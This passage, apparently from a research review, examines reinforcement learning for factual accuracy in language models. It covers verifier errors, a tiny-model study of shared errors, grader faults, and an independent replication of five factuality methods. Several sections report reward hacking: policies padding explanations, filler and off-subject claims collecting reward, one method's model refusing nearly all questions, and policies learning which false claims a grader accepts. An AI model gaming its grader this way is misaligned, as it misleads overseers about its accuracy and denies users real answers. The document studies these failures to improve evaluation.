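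In a simpler simulation, they varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. With a share of 10 percent, correctness improved during training. With 30 percent, it rose and then fell, and with 50 percent, it fell from the beginning. Zhang's share of about 15 percent is close to the 10 percent at which correctness improved, so the two studies may conflict less than their main results suggest. But the tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly.

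### Errors shared across questions

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose another reason why results differ. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In one condition, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another, all 64 problems shared the same one. The verifier's false positive rate was identical in both.

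Before training, about 13 percent of the answers the grader accepted were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own error. When all the problems shared one error, the share ended at 16 percent, with a standard error of 5 points, so it may not have changed. Larger training steps or other algorithms clearly amplified the shared error. Under GRPO, the share of wrong answers fell by 10 points when the errors were separate and rose by 66 points when they were the same.

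This happens because one set of parameters produces the answers to every problem. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts "47" on one problem. Rewarding that answer makes the model slightly more likely to give it on other problems too, and rejecting it on those problems makes the model less likely to give it anywhere. An error therefore spreads only if the verifier accepts it on most problems. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

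The researchers compared two repairs to the verifier that removed equal numbers of errors. Removing the shared error led to an accuracy of 98.7 percent after training, while removing the separate errors led to 90.9 percent. With larger training steps, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as an alternative to repair. In the condition with separate errors, raising the penalty's coefficient β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because it held the policy to its original mix of right and wrong answers.

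The model had about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the errors during its initial training. In a full-sized language model, the shared error is more likely to be a habit, such as giving a precise date for every event, than one identical answer. Li and colleagues have not tested their explanation on such a model.

### Which kinds of error do harm

The fourth study, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), compares different faults in the grader on a single task. A model with 4 billion parameters was given decisions made by access policies, which are rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. The model had to explain each decision by naming the features that mattered. A program could work out exactly which features did, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation.

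The true score runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.73 before training. Two values in a cell come from two training runs.

| Grader's fault | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| One rule missing from its copy of the policy | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.64 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.71 |
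| Checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

The grader in the last row cannot detect padding, because naming extra features never makes an explanation insufficient. In its first run, it reported a score of 0.94 when the true score had fallen to 0.67. One explanation named eight features when three were enough, much as policies trained with claim-counting rewards add filler claims. The grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 updates gave the policy no training signal.

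Random errors did harm here, which qualifies the example of the two birth years. The error rates apply to each of ten features, so at a 15 percent error rate, about 80 percent of the scores contained at least one error. Similarly, when a grader checks 20 claims in a biography, a modest error rate per claim can add up to a noisy score.

The grader with a missing rule is the closest match to a grader with an outdated source, and it did no measurable harm. In a separate check, deleting the most influential rule changed the correct decision in 10 percent of cases but made the grader rank the worse of two explanations higher in only 4 percent. This may explain the result, because GRPO compares answers with one another, so a grader that scores them wrongly can still train the model correctly if it ranks them correctly. This limits the argument that bad sources entrench mistakes. A biography with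 20 claims may still be ranked correctly when one page is out of date, but for a question about a single birth year, a wrong source reverses the ranking.

The size of the damage from padding did not replicate. It was about 0.22 in the original experiment, measured against training with the exact grader, but between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs with other models and settings. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. Padding did damage every time, so its harmfulness is more certain than any estimate of the amount.

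### Applying the results to retrieved evidence

The theories of Li and Moya both assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If a source gives the wrong birth year, the grader rejects the true one, which breaks that assumption. Inheritance is then no longer the neutral outcome, because even the exact optimum favors the wrong year. The dispute applies more directly to claims that no page mentions, which Binary RAR accepts whether they are true or false.

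Li and colleagues' result suggests that invented claims of this kind could spread, because Binary RAR accepts them on every prompt. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments, however, unsupported claims became much less common. This is probably because the policy cannot predict which inventions a page will contradict, so inventing remains risky. Invented claims should be more likely to spread on subjects that the stored pages barely cover.

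An isolated misprint is less likely to spread to other questions, but a source can also be systematically wrong. Suppose a website lists baptism dates as birth dates for hundreds of painters. If the policy learned from the same website before reinforcement learning, it already makes that mistake, and the grader now marks it correct on question after question. Li and colleagues found amplification when the verifier's errors matched ones the model already made across many problems. Web pages and language models probably share errors quite often, since the models learn from the web.

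A developer cannot find these errors by studying the training run alone, as Moya and colleagues prove for accepted errors in general. If the page gives the painter's birth year as 1874, the answers, rewards and updates are the same whether he was born in 1874 or 1871, so finding the error requires outside information. In their digit task, the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to push training away from the errors, which raised correctness to 95.2 percent. With retrieved evidence, checking only accepted answers could reveal that 1874 is wrong, but the correct answer, 1871, would still earn no reward until someone corrected the source.

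Zhang's method can begin before training. For each task, he drew 16 programs from the starting model and measured how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the larger set. These failures were a good predictor of which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match in order). A developer using retrieval could likewise grade the starting model's answers twice, once against the stored pages and once against a more reliable source, such as a museum's catalog. Before training the policy, the developer could then correct or drop the prompts on which the two grades differ.

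## Independent tests of the reported gains

Most published gains from factuality training come from the teams that designed the methods, and each team chose its own model, questions and measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, released in October 2026, is the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods and compare them under the same conditions.

- FLAME (2024) trains a model on its own answers to factual questions, then uses DPO on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision.
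- FactAlign, the method of Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad according to how many of their claims Wikipedia supports, and trains on those labels without needing pairs.
- KnowRL, from Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, uses GRPO with rewards for the required format, a correct final answer and reasoning that Wikipedia supports.
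- FactGRPO is the replication's name for Meta's claim-counting reward.
- *FAITH* (2026) estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, trains with PPO, and finally corrects the output with retrieved documents.

### Repeating the original experiments

The replication team first repeated each of the five experiments in its original setup, as far as the released code and data allowed, and reproduced none of them in full.

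For FLAME, the team retrained a 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than a model with standard training, compared with a gain of 5.6 in the original paper. The paper also claimed no loss of helpfulness, but in the team's test a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 38 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the original. The team had to substitute its own reward models for unreleased ones, which may explain part of the difference in results.

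FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point by 2.7 points on F1@100. When the team trained a smaller model with the same method, its score fell by 2.6 points. That run left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mix into training, and Huang and Chen's own version without that data also lost a little. The gain therefore seems to depend on the general preference data as well as the factuality labels.

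KnowRL's score rose even though the model answered fewer questions correctly. Ren and colleagues report that one model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 1.9 to 4.6 percent, counting only the questions it did not refuse. The replication team tested the released model on 500 questions and also found a rise, from 2.0 to 5.7 percent. But refusals had risen from 10 to 93 percent, and the model answered only two of the remaining 35 questions correctly, compared with nine correct answers before.

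According to the replication, KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, which is higher than the score for refusing only when p is above two thirds. In four of the replication team's training runs, the model ended up refusing about 97 percent or more of questions. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's, or skipped the preliminary supervised training. With that training and the paper's settings, refusals stayed near 0.2 percent.

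FactGRPO's precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. Meta's paper reported gains of about 20 points on each. The number of supported claims fell, whereas Meta had reported an increase. For FAITH, reinforcement learning added 0.3 points of precision, compared with 1.2 in the original paper. The full published system gained about 10 points, but most of that came from the final retrieval stage, which the team could not run because the data arrived too late.

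### The five methods on one model

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested all five models in the same way. GPT-4o graded answers to short questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. VeriScore checked long answers to prompts from Biographies and Alpaca-Fact against web search results. Claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt receive no credit in the last column below. All figures are percentages except the number of claims.

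| Method | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
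| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One was FAITH's precision on relevant claims, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. The other was FactGRPO's F1@20 for biographies, which was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model, when VeriScore counted only relevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when the team set K to 23 instead of 20. On Alpaca-Fact, no method significantly outperformed the untrained model.

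FactGRPO's small gain probably did not come from its reward. Without the relevance filter, its F1@20 was 0.370 before training, 0.394 after the preliminary supervised stage and 0.383 after reinforcement learning. Its 18-point loss on TruthfulQA also appeared in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning then corrected 38 wrong answers but introduced errors in 42 that had been right.

The model declined far fewer questions after training with either method, which is a more serious change. The untrained model answered 3.4 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, declined 81.2 percent and got about 15 percent wrong. FactGRPO got 53 percent wrong and FAITH 95 percent. Judged only by the share of correct answers, both methods would seem to have helped slightly.

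### What the rewards paid for

FactGRPO's reward credited true statements about the wrong subject. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factual part of the reward was 0.93, the same as for an answer with 13 supported claims out of 13. Another reply, to a prompt about a humorist called Shaolin, described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

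These replies come from a run in which the team left out the relevance term. A second run included it, but the reward still rose with the number of filler claims. The term can add at most 0.1 and added about 0.03 on average. The team found no measurable benefit from it, though Meta had found a clear one with longer training.

Filler claims appeared in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36 to 46 percent range for methods that wrote long answers. These figures show that the reward leaves a common fault uncorrected and that a policy could exploit it, but they do not show that FactGRPO's policy learned to do so.

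KnowRL and FAITH have a different problem, because both designed their rewards for short questions with a stored answer. On open-ended prompts, KnowRL's model never produced the required format, its fact check had no page to compare against, and its answers grew longer and less accurate. FAITH's reward model learned to accept any answer contained in the stored one, but its model's short outputs came more directly from the supervised stage, which used short stored answers. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 in that stage and stayed short afterward.

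The team also scored each method's answers with the other methods' rewards. The untrained model scored higher on FLAME's reward than FLAME's own model did. FactGRPO's model scored highest on its own reward only because every other model's answers lacked the format that reward requires. A rising score on any of these rewards is therefore weak evidence of more accurate answers.

### How reliable are the scores?

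When the team checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35 to 14 percent. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, which is unsurprising because an article leaves out much of a person's life. More importantly, FactGRPO and FLAME moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

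Several other choices mattered more than the training method. Using a second judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although FactGRPO's and FAITH's large losses remained. Changing K shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 on the same answers. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of the answers.

Two members of the team then checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. They judged whether the search results supported each claim, not whether it was true. Where the two agreed, they found support for 97 percent of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also for 35 percent of those it had rejected.

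If those rates held for all biography claims, a measured precision of 35 percent would correspond to a true support rate of about 57 percent (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because the two annotators agreed on just 78 percent of claims and the sample was not representative. Because of these errors, a policy in training often loses reward for claims that the search results support.

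The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators agreed with 99 percent of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one. The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, so the real effect of filler is probably smaller. The share of FactGRPO's biographies that contain actual filler may likewise be below 36 percent.

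### What the replication leaves open

The common benchmark fairly compares the versions the team could train, but those versions were weaker than the originals. The team trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, rather than the whole model, and trained each method only once. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its gains in the original setup were also roughly a tenth of Meta's. The method may need more training, but the reward hardly moved during those steps, so it also may not have been working.

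FLAME had another disadvantage on the common benchmark. It is mainly a way to train a model on its own answers, because answers from elsewhere may contain facts the model does not know. The team instead reused answers written by people and by a different, older Llama model. A poor result there is therefore weak evidence about how well FLAME works as designed.

The benchmark did not include Binary RAR. Two of its four authors work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that may have a commercial interest in showing that training alone does not make models reliable. However, the team released its code and models, and also criticized automatic fact-checking. No later replication of the five methods appears to have been published.

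Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can change how well a model recalls facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64 to 70 percent on TriviaQA, from 30 to 46 on Natural Questions and from 24 to 31 on PopQA. Accuracy fell from 5.4 to 4.7 percent on SimpleQA, the only one of the four datasets that is also in the replication's common benchmark. The benchmark may therefore have missed some improvement because its questions are hard, although *Beyond Reasoning* did not test any of the five methods.

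### VeriScore and Binary RAR as baselines

*Only Say What You Know*, released in May 2026, provides some of the missing evidence on Binary RAR. It introduces a rival method and uses a VeriScore reward and Binary RAR as baselines. The researchers trained five models and used VeriScore to measure precision and recall on five sets of long-answer questions. Each cell gives three average scores in percent: before training, after training with the VeriScore reward, and after training with Binary RAR.

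| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

Neither reward changed average precision by more than 2.5 points. The Llama models' overall scores rose only because their answers contained more supported claims. Since precision stayed about the same or fell, the number of unsupported claims must also have grown. The Llama models were also first trained to reason, which may account for part of the change.

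The rerun differs most from Binary RAR's published results on Qwen3-8B, which both teams trained. Before training, the model's precision on biographies was about 30 percent in both cases. Chen, Asai and colleagues raised it to 54 percent with Binary RAR and 48 percent with VeriScore, but in the rerun it stayed at 30 percent with either reward. Because neither reward helped, the cause is more likely to be a difference in the training, such as the prompts or the number of steps, than a flaw specific to Binary RAR. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than their own method. Even so, the result suggests that the published gains are hard to obtain without the original settings.

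The rival method uses VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the rewritten answer. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 percent, while recall fell from 79.4 to 73.1 percent. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the precision gain may come from the model learning to satisfy VeriScore rather than becoming more accurate.

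### Testing with the grader used in training

Suppose 60 of every 100 claims in a policy's answers are true, both before and after training. The training grader accepts all the true claims. Before training, it also wrongly accepts 10 of the 40 false ones. During training, the policy learns which kinds of false claim the grader misses, and afterward the grader accepts 30 of the 40. Precision measured by the grader has risen from 70 to 90 percent, although the answers are no more accurate.

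What a separate test grader reports depends on how many of these mistakes it shares. If it also accepts all true claims and rejects the remaining false ones, then

measured gain = real gain + s · (increase in false claims the training grader accepts)

where s is the share of those false claims that the test grader also accepts. In this example, the real gain is zero and the increase is 20 points. A test grader that makes all the same mistakes reports a 20-point gain, one that makes half of them reports 10 points, and one that makes none reports no gain. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this kind of gap between their weak training verifier and a separate panel, on science questions as well as medical ones.

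In FactAlign's original evaluation, Huang and Chen scored the trained models with the same method they had used to label the training answers, in which GPT-3.5 extracted claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Their evaluator's counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with those of SAFE, which uses Google Search. They measured this correlation in preliminary experiments, so it doesn't show that the two evaluators would still agree on answers from a policy trained on labels from one of them.

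The overlap in sources seems to have mattered little in this case. The replication team tested the released FactAlign model and measured a gain of 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 with a rebuilt copy of the Wikipedia collection used in training. In the web test, unsupported claims fell by 19 percent and supported claims rose by 6 percent. Both tests used SAFE's procedure for extracting and checking claims, so they could not reveal mistakes built into that procedure.

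FactGRPO showed almost no gain on the common benchmark, even though VeriScore both supplied its reward and graded its long answers. That overlap should have inflated its score, which makes the result more telling. But overlap does not always raise a model's score, since FactGRPO did better relative to the untrained model when the evidence came from Wikipedia, which its reward had not used.

A fairer test of a policy trained on web search would use a source that the training grader did not use, such as a biographical dictionary. The source must cover the people described, or the test will count true claims as failures. The verifier should come from a different model family and extract claims by different rules. Replacing only the language model would keep any rule that treats missing evidence as an error.

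The test should also report the number of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims per answer, to show whether precision rose because the policy wrote less or padded more. For short questions, it should report correct, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions, which would have made KnowRL's fall from nine correct answers to two obvious.

People outside the research team should check a sample of claims without knowing which model wrote them or how the grader labeled them. The sample should include answers written after training, because those would show any ways the policy has learned to exploit the grader. Min and colleagues estimate that checking a biography costs $4, so checking 100 from before training and 100 from after would cost about $800.
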